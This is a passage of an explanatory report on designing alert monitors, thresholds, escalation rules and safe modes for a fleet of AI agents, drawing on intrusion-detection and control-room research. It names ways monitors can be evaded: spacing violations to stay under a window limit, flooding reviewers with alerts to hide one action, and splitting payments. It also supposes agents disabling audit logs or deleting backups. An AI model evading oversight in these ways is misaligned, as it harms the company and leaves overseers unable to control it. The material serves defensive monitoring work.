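Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two attacks a day that each leave traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of the traces at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every trace.

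Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. He assumed his inputs and didn't measure them, as he acknowledges, but the conclusion holds for any inputs in which violations are rare enough. In the 50-agent example, raising detection from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more:

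| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 0.09% | 400 hours |
| 0.1% | 240 | 0.9% | 40 hours |
| 0.01% | 24 | 8% | 4.4 hours |
| 0.001% | 2.4 | 47% | 46 minutes |

The table overstates performance in the lower rows because it assumes 90% detection in every row. In practice, a threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms would also miss more violations.

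Benchmarks such as Wu and Gong's tend to hide this because they contain so many violations. On a test set where half the actions are violations, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. A developer can take d and f from a benchmark if its cases resemble the real work, but p has to come from the company's own agents. It's the hardest of the three to estimate, since the company knows only about the violations that somebody noticed. If p were really one in 1,000, precision would be 47%, and the company's agents would commit 240 violations a day.

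False-alarm rates also depend on whether they count actions or whole runs. If a run has 100 actions and false alarms are independent, a monitor that flags 0.1% of permitted actions would flag 9.5% of harmless runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). That is more than five times the 1.7% of harmless runs that Claude Code's Auto Mode with Tether's policy stopped on LinuxArena.

A monitor with 1% precision can still be worth running. In the example, reviewers spend about 19 hours for each true alert they find. That may be worthwhile if the alert stops a $90,000 transfer, but not if it only shows that an agent opened the wrong spreadsheet. The precision a company should accept therefore depends on how much harm a missed violation would do, so it should not use one threshold for every rule.

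Axelsson also calculated how likely an action is to be a violation when it raises no alert. In the 50-agent example, the chance is about one in a million. It is this low mainly because violations are rare, at only one in 100,000 actions. The monitor still misses about 88 violations a year.

### Setting a threshold from a false-alarm budget

A developer can also choose a threshold by starting from the number of false alarms the company can tolerate. One reviewer working eight hours a day can read 48 alerts. If about two of them are real, up to 46 can be false, which is 0.019% of the day's actions. The developer then needs a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below that level.

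*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical method for this. After every step of an agent's run, its monitor estimates the probability that the run will fail within a set number of further steps. Failure here means not completing the task, rather than breaking a rule, but the calibration method works for any score. The team trained the monitor on recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-bench (customer service), SkillsBench (coding) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

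To calibrate the threshold, they take n successful runs that played no part in training and record the highest risk score that each run reached. They sort these n values from lowest to highest. For a budget α, they compute

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

and put the threshold just above the k-th value. With 19 runs and a budget of 10%, k is 18, so only the run with the highest score could set off an alarm. If future successful runs resemble those in the calibration set, the chance that a new one causes a false alarm is at most 10%.

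The false-alarm guarantee, like the one for missed violations, holds only on average. On τ²-bench, the false-alarm rate on test runs was between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on how many steps ahead the monitor looked. Changing the model or tools could move the rate further from the target.

A strict budget also needs a lot of data. When n + 1 is smaller than 1/α, k is larger than n, and the method allows no alerts. Nine runs are enough for a 10% budget. Applied to single actions, the 0.019% budget needs about 5,200 examples of permitted actions, and a budget of one in 100,000 needs about 100,000. With the minimum number of examples, the threshold sits just above the highest score. If the examples include a real violation and it has the highest score, the monitor won't flag the next violation like it. In the company's own logs, 100,000 unchecked actions would contain about one violation.

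### How a budget can silence a monitor

At a nominal budget of 10%, PrefixGuard's main monitor, a small neural network, warned of from 56.1% of failed runs (on WebArena) to 93.0% (on τ²-bench), averaged over the warning horizons. Huang and colleagues also tested state machines, which are simpler models that an engineer can inspect. Each step moves the run from one state to another, and each state has a fixed risk score. For one comparison, they trained 48 state machines directly on the recorded steps, using four size limits and three random seeds on each benchmark.

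Of those 48 models, 25 raised no alert on any test run, including all 12 WebArena models. Warnings were usable only on τ²-bench, where models with 16 states flagged 83.7% of failed runs and 8.8% of successful ones. On the other benchmarks, no size of model flagged more than 31.3% of failed runs on average.

The silent models were calibrated correctly according to the rule. A state machine with a few dozen states can produce only a few different scores, so many runs tie for the highest. Huang and colleagues traced this in another set of state machines derived from the main monitor. On WebArena, they calibrated with 136 successful runs, and the budget let at most 12 of them exceed the threshold. But in every model, between 15 and 62 of those runs had passed through the riskiest state, so raising an alert there would have exceeded the budget. The threshold therefore had to be higher than any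 score the model could give.

On WebArena, these state machines ranked runs by risk almost as well as the neural network, keeping 90% to 97% of its score, but none could raise an alert at the chosen budget. In a 96-step run on a Python-to-Scala task from SkillsBench, the neural network raised an alert at step 3, while the state machine never did. Increasing the number of states on SkillsBench from 9–14 to 80–167 made the scores finer and cut the number of state machines that raised no alerts from 13 of 24 to one.

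The same thing could happen with a language-model judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. If it gives 15% of harmless runs the top score, even alerting only on that score would exceed a 10% budget for false alerts, so the judge can never raise an alert. To an operator, this looks the same as a week without violations. Replaying some recorded violations after each calibration would expose the problem quickly and seems worth doing.

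Meeting a false-alarm budget doesn't guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on how often runs fail. About a third of the τ²-bench runs fail. With warnings three steps ahead, the main monitor caught nearly all of those failures at a false-alarm rate of 12.3%, for a precision of about 80%. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.8%. Divided into runs of 100 actions, the company's 240,000 daily actions would make 2,400 runs, so a 10% budget per run would again allow about 240 false alerts a day.

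Staying within the budget doesn't ensure that alarms arrive in time. A simple statistical detector in the same study flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks while staying within 10%, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it did. Budgets also add up across rules, so if a company has 20 rules and allows each a false-positive rate of 0.1%, together they could flag up to 2% of permitted actions, or 4,800 a day.

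### What floods do to the people who read alerts

If the company's 242 alerts arrived evenly, one would come every six minutes. Engineers who design control rooms for refineries and chemical plants have had to work out how many alarms a person can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, classifies a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 gives similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

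By those figures, 242 alerts a day is manageable, but the company's reviewers need ten minutes for each one, whereas an operator can often deal with a plant alarm in a minute or so. A single review desk, staffed day and night, gets through 144 alerts a day. After the first day 98 are left over, and a new alert at the back of the queue waits more than 16 hours, during which the agent that caused it will take thousands more actions.

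Alerts also come in bursts. When a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, all 50 agents may trigger the same badly written rule within minutes. Industrial plants have a more dangerous version of this problem, because one fault disturbs everything downstream and each disturbance sets off its own alarm.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about 25 a minute. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control-room displays also gave them no proper overview of the process.

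The alarms were not the only cause. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Still, the case shows that cutting false alarms won't prevent every alarm flood, since many alarms in a plant emergency report real problems. The lessons drawn by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, include that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, and that someone should document the response each alarm requires. The second lesson would be a good test for agent alert rules, because an alert probably shouldn't go to a reviewer if nobody can say what the reviewer should do about it.

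A team that reviews agents' alerts most closely resembles a security operations centre, where analysts sort through alarms about possible break-ins. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from such centres and interviewed 21 in seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. Survey respondents were split on whether the tools often miss attacks.

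The analysts interviewed distinguished alarms with no real security event behind them from "benign triggers", where the alarm is correct but the behaviour is legitimate or the organisation has chosen to accept it. One example is an alarm about an outdated version of Java on an old system that the company has to keep. The analysts said most of their false positives were benign triggers.

Monitors for agents will have many benign triggers. If a policy forbids reading password files and a user asks an agent to change a password, the resulting alert is accurate but unwanted. A better detector won't help, because the policy needs an exception. Benign triggers also make measured precision hard to interpret. If the company counts them as real violations because they break the rule as written, its precision may look excellent even though its reviewers spend the day closing alerts that require no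 action.

Axelsson expected that if a large share of alarms were false, a security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. This was his opinion, and he had no experimental evidence for it. Alahmadi and colleagues likewise link excessive alarms to mistrust and slower responses, and describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool that had cost $1.6 million found the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the security staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off.

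Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that people may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that most centres avoid automatic responses because false positives have made staff distrust their tools. Scepticism is a plausible explanation, but the fact that people ignored one alarm doesn't show why they did. The study is also small, and its participants were recruited through senior managers. It recorded what analysts think of their tools but did not measure how often the tools are wrong. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two studies may disagree partly because analysts in one counted benign triggers as false and those in the other did not.

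At a precision of 1%, a reviewer who closes every alert without reading it is right 99% of the time but misses every real problem. This reviewer will look outstanding if the company measures accuracy, and even better if it measures the number of alerts closed, as some security centres do according to Alahmadi and colleagues.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The obvious first step is to fix the rules that cause the most false alarms. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, the baggage gate was almost always wrong. A company that records the outcome of each review can find such a rule within days, then repair or remove it. Axelsson, more strictly, advised designers to leave out any rule that harmless activity had even a remote chance of setting off. He also warned that making a pattern more general, to catch more variants of an attack, adds false alarms. Following his advice strictly would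 exclude most rules that need judgement, including the one about personal data in emails.

A company can also raise the base rate of violations by monitoring fewer actions. Suppose that 1% of the agents' actions, such as payments and messages to outsiders, account for 80% of the violations. If the monitor raises alerts only on those 2,400 actions, it produces about 1.7 true alerts and 2.4 false ones a day. Precision rises from under 1% to 42%, and reviewing the alerts takes about 41 minutes a day. However, overall detection falls from 90% to 72%, and the monitor misses violations that start with actions that seem harmless. The company should keep recording the other actions so that an investigator can review them later.

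Merging duplicates works best when one cause produces many alerts. If 200 of the day's 240 false alerts come from the same misfiring rule, grouping them leaves about 43 items to review. But a reviewer may open one or two entries, see that they are harmless, and close the whole group with a real violation inside it. A group can also keep growing after someone has closed it. At a minimum, a merged alert should show how many entries it has and reopen when a new entry differs in an important way, such as the recipient or the amount.

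Ranking alerts by severity lets reviewers use their limited time on the ones that could matter most. It works only if few alerts get the top rank, and EEMUA 191 suggests about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. But if reviewers can read only 48 of 242 alerts, the other 194 go unread, and those are likely to include any violation made up of small steps. The ten $9,000 payments to one supplier would each rank low, if they raised alerts at all. Raising the rank when several minor alerts concern the same supplier or the same data would partly fix this. Ranking also doesn't make staff trust the alerts. The alarm that Target's staff ignored already had a high-risk rating.

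A second-stage judge, usually a slower or more expensive model, reads each alert before a person does. Suppose it passes on 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 26 alerts a day, which take a little over four hours to review, and precision rises to about 8%. Overall detection falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The judge can spend a minute on each alert because it reads 242 alerts rather than 240,000 actions.

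Those figures depend on the judge making different mistakes from the first monitor, which is far from certain. The judge receives only the cases the first monitor flagged, and these are likely to be harder than average. If both use the same model and the judge repeats nine in ten of the first monitor's false alarms (the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found for agents' failures), 216 of the 240 remain.

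Nobody reads the alerts that a second-stage judge dismisses, so its wrong dismissals go unnoticed. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts barely helps when violations are this rare. The judge in the example dismisses about 216 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses a real violation about once every nine days, so someone who rereads five dismissed alerts a day would find a mistake roughly once every 400 days. It is much quicker to add recorded violations to the judge's queue and count how many it passes on. This test covers only the kinds of violation that the company already knows about. Sistla and colleagues also found that a judge may reach different verdicts on the same trajectory, so each test case needs several tries.

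The crudest remedy is a rate limit, which might allow each rule ten alerts an hour and drop the rest. This protects reviewers from a rule that suddenly misfires hundreds of times, but if the eleventh alert is the real one, they never receive it. The limit also drops most alerts just when something unusual is happening. It would be safer to store the surplus alerts and tell reviewers how many there are. Any rule that escalates after a certain number of alerts needs to count them before the limit is applied, even though false alerts in that count can cause a false escalation.

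Someone can also cause a flood of alerts deliberately, to hide one action while reviewers are overloaded or used to dismissing alerts. Axelsson notes that guards grow lax about ordinary burglar alarms in the same way. A sudden rise in alerts therefore needs explaining, even if every alert reviewed so far was harmless.

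## How many alerts, in what period, should trigger escalation?

Fewer than one in a hundred of the company's alerts is real, so putting all 50 agents into safe mode at every alert would stop them about ten times an hour because of false alarms. A cluster of alerts is better evidence than a single alert. If the monitor normally raises one or two alerts in ten minutes and then raises nine, either the agents or the monitor has changed. An escalation rule sets in advance how large a cluster must be for the system to act without waiting for a reviewer. The rule trips when it switches the system into safe mode, and a false trip is one with no real cause.

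### Five ways to count

A window rule counts the alerts of the last T minutes:

trip if N(t) ≥ k, where N(t) is the number of alerts between t − T and t

The monitor records the time of each new alert, deletes times more than T minutes old, and escalates if at least k remain. A cruder version divides the day into separate windows and restarts the count in each.

An in-a-row rule needs only one number, R:

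R = R + 1 after a flagged check, R = 0 after an unflagged one; trip if R ≥ k

This works well for a quantity that the monitor measures at regular intervals, such as load, but badly for agents' actions, because one harmless action between two violations sets R back to zero. It also protects against false trips less than it appears to. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company should see three false alerts in a row from the same agent about once in 11 years, if false alerts are independent. But whatever caused one false alert often causes the next. If each has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the company's 240 daily false alerts form about 120 runs, and about 30 of those reach three alerts.

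In a leaky bucket, each alert adds 1 to a level L, which drains at a steady rate of c per hour. When an alert arrives d hours after the previous one:

L = max(0, L − c·d) + 1; trip if L ≥ h

Alerts that arrive more slowly than c mostly drain away, while a lasting faster rate fills the bucket.

A severity-weighted sum replaces the 1 for each alert with a weight w, for example 1 for low severity, 3 for medium and 8 for high:

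trip if the weights of all alerts in the last T minutes add up to at least H

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S of evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r); trip if S_t ≥ h

Here x_t is the evidence from period t, and r is an allowance that the monitor subtracts every period. r is a little above the normal average of x, so S stays near zero in ordinary operation and climbs when the evidence stays high. A leaky bucket is a CUSUM in which x is the number of alerts and r is the number that drains away each period. x can also be a risk score, so CUSUM can add up signs that are each too weak to raise an alert.

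### Fifty agents and a ten-minute window

At ten false alerts an hour, a ten-minute window contains m = 1.67 on average. If false alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution:

P(exactly n alerts) = e^(−m) · mⁿ / n!

Adding up the terms from n = k upwards gives the chance that the rule trips falsely in a given window. For k = 5 the chance is 2.75%, and since a day has 144 separate ten-minute windows, the rule trips falsely about four times a day. For k = 8 the chance is 0.034%, or about one false trip every 20 days.

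False trips add up over the windows in a day, just as false alarms do over the actions in a run, but how fast depends on whether the checks are independent. For ten checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 40.1% if the checks are independent, and anywhere between 5% and 50% if they are not.

Separate windows can miss a burst of alerts that crosses a boundary. If eight alerts arrive within a few minutes, four on each side of the boundary, neither window trips. A sliding window catches this burst, but it also trips on every chance cluster that separate windows would have split. At k = 8, it trips falsely about once every four days.

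| k | Separate windows, 50 agents | Sliding window, 50 agents (approximate) | Separate windows, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 a day | 10 a day | 35 a day |
| 7 | one in 4 days | 1 a day | 8 a day |
| 8 | one in 20 days | one in 4 days | 3 a day |
| 9 | one in 112 days | one in 18 days | 1 a day |
| 10 | one in 690 days | one in 97 days | one in 3 days |

For 50 agents, a sliding window needs a threshold one alert higher than separate windows do to get a similar rate of false trips. That seems worthwhile to remove the boundaries between windows.

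A higher k also delays the trip when something is really wrong. Suppose one agent starts causing an alert every minute. Together with the usual 1.67 false alerts, the count in a sliding window reaches eight after roughly six minutes and nine after seven. Raising k from eight to nine therefore lets the 50 agents take about 170 more actions before the trip, but it cuts false trips from about eight a month to fewer than two. Raising k from nine to ten delays the trip by another minute and prevents only about one more false trip a month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an agent can do in a minute and how much work the company loses when all 50 agents stop.

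### When false alerts arrive together

The Poisson model assumes that one false alert doesn't make another more likely. That assumption will often be wrong when fifty copies of one agent work through similar invoices. Suppose the company still has 240 false alerts a day, but they arrive in pairs. With k = 8 and separate windows, the rule then trips falsely 1.5 times a day instead of once in 20 days. If the alerts arrive in groups of four, two groups in the same window are enough to trip the rule, which happens nine or ten times a day.

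Merging each group of alerts into one incident before counting would solve most of this. Groups of four would become 60 incidents a day, and five would fall in one window by chance only about once in three months. But merging also makes real problems look smaller. When the monitor blocks five of the ten $9,000 payments to one supplier, they count as one incident. A company that counts incidents therefore needs a separate limit on the size of a single incident.

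An uneven workload has a similar effect. If the agents do all their work in eight hours, the same 240 false alerts arrive at 30 an hour, and k = 8 trips falsely about six times a day. To keep the threshold in line with the amount of work, the company could set k separately for busy and quiet hours, or define windows by a fixed number of actions instead of minutes.

It is a mistake to let the threshold follow the warning signal, as Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) found with their system in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*. The system monitors language-model agents for overload and splits an overloaded agent into two specialised ones. It combines six signals, including queue length, tool errors and how many kinds of work the agent is mixing, into an index. The split begins when the index exceeds a threshold at three consecutive ticks. In the first version, the system continually reset the threshold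 to the 95th percentile of all index values so far. Under sustained overload the threshold rose with the index, so the split never triggered.

When the threshold is the 95th percentile of all ticks so far, a lasting jump in load soon raises it. After 38 normal ticks, two overloaded ones already make up 5% of the record, so the threshold soon lies among the overloaded values, and three ticks in a row above it become unlikely. Sidik and colleagues fixed this by calculating the threshold from the first 20 ticks and then freezing it. In the repeated run, overload began at tick 38 and the trigger fired at tick 41.

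That was one logged run, and the system detects overload rather than violations. In a later test, the trigger fired in 25% to 55% of runs, but that test used a mathematical simulator instead of language-model agents. Freezing the threshold after the warm-up is also risky, because twenty ticks are very few for estimating a 95th percentile, and if an agent is already misbehaving during that time, its misbehaviour becomes the standard for normal. Recalculating the threshold occasionally from reviewed logs would be safer.

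*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM for groups of agents with a threshold that adjusts itself continually. It claims that only a chosen share of steps will raise a false alarm in the long run. This guarantee assumes that no change has occurred. If the threshold keeps adjusting during a long incident, it could rise much as it did in the system that Sidik and colleagues had to repair.

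### More agents under the same rule

When the company grows from 50 agents to 100, false alerts double to 20 an hour. With separate windows, k = 8 then triggers a false escalation three times a day instead of once in 20 days, even though the rule and the monitor's accuracy haven't changed.

Doubling k to 16 would raise the threshold more than necessary, because the average count doubles but random variation grows only by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2. For 100 agents, k = 12 is enough to keep false trips to one every 37 days, and for 500 agents, k = 33 gives one every 26 days.

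Raising k in this way keeps false trips rare, but a real incident must then produce more alerts to trigger a response. To reach k, it must add about six alerts to the average count with 50 agents, about nine with 100, and about 16 with 500. One misbehaving agent is therefore harder to detect in a large group, even though it does as much damage as it would in a small one.

Counting each agent separately avoids this. If false alerts are spread evenly over the 50 agents, a limit of three alerts per agent in ten minutes produces about one false trip every 23 days across the company. An agent that causes an alert every minute reaches that limit in about three minutes, and the system can pause that agent alone. In practice, false alerts won't be spread evenly. An agent whose unusual work causes a fifth of them will trip its counter falsely on most days, so it needs a higher limit.

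Per-agent counters can't detect a problem that causes one alert at each of ten agents. A company can count both per agent and across all agents, but the false trips from the two counts add up. With the per-agent limit of three and a shared limit of k = 8, 50 agents would have a false trip about once every 11 days.

### Violations spaced out to stay under the limit

Suppose an agent causes exactly one alert every ten minutes, which adds 144 alerts a day but only one to any window. The sliding window with k = 9 then trips only when eight false alerts fall in the same window. This takes about four days on average, and by then the agent has caused more than 500 alerts.

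A leaky bucket is better at detecting this pattern because small excesses accumulate over hours. Its drain rate should lie between the normal rate of alerts and the rate the company wants to detect. For 10 and 16 alerts an hour, theory gives:

c = (16 − 10) / ln(16 / 10) = 12.8 an hour

Rounding c to 12 and setting the limit at 16 produces almost the same rate of false trips as the sliding window.

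| Rule for 50 agents | False trips | Delay if an agent causes one alert a minute | Delay if it causes one alert every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, k = 9 in ten minutes | one in 18 days | about 7 minutes | about 4 days |
| Leaky bucket, limit 16, draining 12 an hour | one in 19 days | about 14 minutes | under 4 hours |

The window detects a sudden burst twice as fast as the bucket does, but the bucket detects the slow agent about 25 times as fast. Running both would cause a false trip roughly every nine days. If that is too often, the company can raise both limits slightly.

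Raising a CUSUM rule's threshold, h, lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially, while the delay in detection grows only in proportion to h. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, notes the delay and states the classical result for false alarms. If each x is the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is after a change than before it, then setting h = log γ makes the expected time to a false alarm at least γ periods. In the example, raising the bucket's limit from 16 to 17 lengthens the time between false trips from 19 days to 27 and delays detection of the slow agent by about 15 minutes.

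The result assumes that successive pieces of evidence are independent, so, like the Poisson calculation, it is less reliable when false alerts arrive in groups. Any rule that counts alerts will also miss an agent that causes too few of them. An agent that causes one alert an hour would trip the bucket after about three days on average, but one that causes a single alert a day would go unnoticed among the 240 false ones. A rule about the harm itself, such as a monthly limit on payments to one supplier, is more likely to catch that agent.

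### How running sums perform in tests

The best test of CUSUM on agents comes from *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). The agent operates a desktop computer through its screen and failed 71 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. After every step, the monitor combines six measurements into one score, including the length of the agent's output, how unfamiliar the screen is, and how often the agent writes phrases such as "going in circles". The monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from the score and adds the result to a running total.

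The team set the limit using only successful runs, so that no more than 10% of such runs should cause an alarm. At that setting, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and raised a false alarm on 6.6% of successful runs. When an alarm brought in a stronger model as planner, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305.

Failed runs tend to be long, so an alarm based only on the number of tokens the agent has written is a serious competitor to CUSUM. In a comparison at the same 10% budget, CUSUM caught 41% of failures and the token count caught 34%. At a 20% budget, the figures were 56% and 38%, so CUSUM still missed almost half the failures. It was weak on failures that happened quickly and with few outward signs, as expected, because it needs time to accumulate evidence. The failures in this comparison were unfinished tasks rather than broken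 rules.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, also runs CUSUM alarms on agents and uses a language-model judge as an escalation layer instead of calling it at every check. This is sensible for an imperfect alarm, because a false alarm triggers an extra model call but doesn't stop anyone's work.

Other evidence doesn't involve agents. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used a learned CUSUM to detect when a model starts to make things up in the text it is generating. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected the onset after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a detector that scores each token separately. These delays exclude the cases that the method missed.

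Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, compared CUSUM with a plain threshold for deciding when a small, fast model should call a large one. The main data were simulated sensor readings from jet engines that run until they fail. CUSUM made 31 calls on average, and the threshold made 152. However, CUSUM's regret, the accumulated extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold, was higher (1,203 against 847), probably because it missed more moments when a call would have helped.

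Another comparison in the same paper favored CUSUM instead. It penalized a missed event ten times as heavily as a call, and the reported reductions imply that CUSUM's total penalty was about a third lower than the threshold's. Both methods used default settings, and Wang notes that tuning improves them considerably, so neither comparison shows which is better. On records of network traffic, CUSUM called the large model for 2.4% of connections and the threshold for 10.0%. CUSUM's F1 score for detecting attacks was 0.910, but a third trigger that called the model for 6.7% of connections had the same score. The score may therefore depend more on the fast model than on the choice of trigger.

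These experiments support CUSUM as an efficient way to detect lasting changes, but none of them tested counting policy alerts across a group of agents and then restricting the whole group.

### Does waiting for several flags in a row help?

Requiring several flags in a row before an alarm removes isolated false ones, which allows a lower threshold for each flag. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the lower threshold makes the first alarm come earlier, using three open language models that sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of space. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity at every token and flags signs of a coming loop. The team tried requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flags, and set the threshold separately for each so that no more than 5% of healthy responses in the calibration data triggered an alarm.

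Requiring more flags did not make the first alarm come earlier. For the basic classifier on Mistral-7B, the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began with one flag required, 110 with 16 and 114 with 64. The lower threshold raised the share of tokens flagged just before the loop from 3% to 41%, but the alarm had to wait for a full run of flags, which cancelled the gain.

De Negri and colleagues studied single models writing text, not agents using tools, but the same trade-off should apply to any rule that requires several flags in a row, because it can't trigger before the last one. Such a rule may make alarms steadier, but a company shouldn't expect it to make them earlier. A fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, as theirs did, because adding a three-in-a-row condition without lowering the threshold will always appear to reduce false alarms.

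### Why one grave alert should bypass the count

A grave alert, such as one for an agent trying to switch off audit logging or delete the company's backups, should trigger a response by itself. Under the window rule with k = 9, the system would wait for eight more alerts, which may never come because one such action can do all the damage. Even if the monitor blocks the attempt, the agent keeps its other powers while the system waits. In a severity-weighted sum, a grave alert should therefore have a weight at least equal to the limit H, such as a weight of 8 when H = 8.

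Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend different responses to different patterns. If a signal breaches a hard threshold, the system immediately restricts what its agents may do. If breaches persist, it switches to a more conservative mode. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise actions before the system commits to them. The proposal is conceptual and the paper doesn't test it, but it avoids applying the same count to a single disaster and a slow accumulation of small errors.

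False alerts limit how drastic a response a bypass can trigger. The EEMUA guide suggests giving 5% of plant alarms the top severity rating. If the same share of the company's 240 daily false alerts had that rating, a bypass to safe mode would mistakenly stop all 50 agents 12 times a day. Limiting these mistaken stops to one every 20 days would require that no more than one in 4,800 false alerts have the top rating. A fixed check on a payment's amount and recipient might achieve this, but a language-model judge probably won't.

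The response can instead match what the alert shows. A serious alert from a judge can pause the agent that caused it and send the case to the front of the reviewers' queue. The system can reserve an immediate stop of all agents for alerts that come from the few checks that are almost never wrong, or that a reviewer has confirmed. Pausing one agent 12 times a day is a nuisance, but the other 49 can keep working each time.

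A weighted sum that includes minor alerts also allows them to trigger escalation on their own. With the weights above, eight low-severity alerts count as much as one high-severity alert, so a badly written rule about file names could put the company into safe mode. Keeping a separate count for each severity level prevents this and makes it easier to explain why the system escalated.

### Checking the limit against real logs

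The Poisson figures are useful for a first choice of k, but real alerts arrive in groups and at changing rates. A company can check its choice by replaying old logs and recording the highest sliding-window count on each day without a known incident. Gao gives a formula for how many independent examples m it needs before it can set any limit at all:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable share of normal days with a false trip, and δ is the acceptable chance that the chosen limit fails to meet that target. For a false trip on one normal day in 20 and 95% confidence, both are 0.05. The company would then need m = 59 normal days and would set the limit just above the highest daily count. For one day in 100 at the same confidence, it would need 299 normal days, and by then it will probably have changed its agents or tools.

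PrefixGuard's calibration rule, by comparison, needs only 19 examples for a 5% budget, because it guarantees only that the budget is met on average. Gao's formula requires 95% confidence that the particular limit in use meets the budget. The stricter standard seems appropriate for a rule that can stop every agent. One of Gao's four tests, on web agents, had only 23 independent calibration examples. The formula requires 29 for a 10% budget, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms.

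Even when a threshold is set with enough data, its false-alarm rate may later exceed the intended limit. In another test, Gao monitored the internal activity of an agent facing prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. With an error of that size, an escalation rule designed to trip falsely once in 20 days would do so about once in ten days.

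## What does a safe mode switch off, and how does the system return to normal?

When the company's window rule trips, its 50 agents lose some of their powers. An agent that can no longer pay an invoice may still read the supplier's emails, draft a reply and hand the case to a person. A safe mode that keeps these abilities disrupts much less work than one that turns everything off. What the safe mode switches off also affects how the system returns to normal, because blocking risky actions also stops the alerts about them.

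### From one blocked action to a full stop

| Response | What still works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Everything except that call | The agent may try another route |
| Pause one agent | The other 49 agents | It doesn't help if several agents share the cause |
| Cut some permissions | All tools except, say, payments and outside email | The remaining tools may still do harm |
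| Read-only running | Reading and drafting | Agents can still read secrets, and work piles up |
| Full stop | Nothing | Tasks stay half finished |

Wang, who interned at the bank Barclays, worked with its model-risk staff on a ladder of this kind for single agents. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose four levels:

1. The agent keeps all its powers, but the monitor records more and a person checks high-risk decisions.
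2. The agent may finish its current task but can't set new goals or start new plans until someone has reviewed the case.
3. The agent loses whole categories of tools, or gets read-only versions of them.
4. The agent runs in a closed environment where tools return realistic but simulated answers, so reviewers can watch what it would have done.

Ending the agent's process is a last resort in this scheme, because a sudden stop can corrupt its state or leave critical work incomplete. The second level suits an agent whose plans are drifting, but not one whose current task is the violation.

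The level depends on the violation and on how capable the agent is. MI9 gives each agent 0 to 3 points for each of 12 abilities, such as replanning, creating its own goals and remembering earlier sessions, and divides the total by 36. An agent with 20 points scores 0.56, which puts it in the third of four risk tiers. It faces a stricter response than an agent in a lower tier would for the same violation.

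On 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The test never applied any of the four levels to a working agent, so neither figure is evidence about them.

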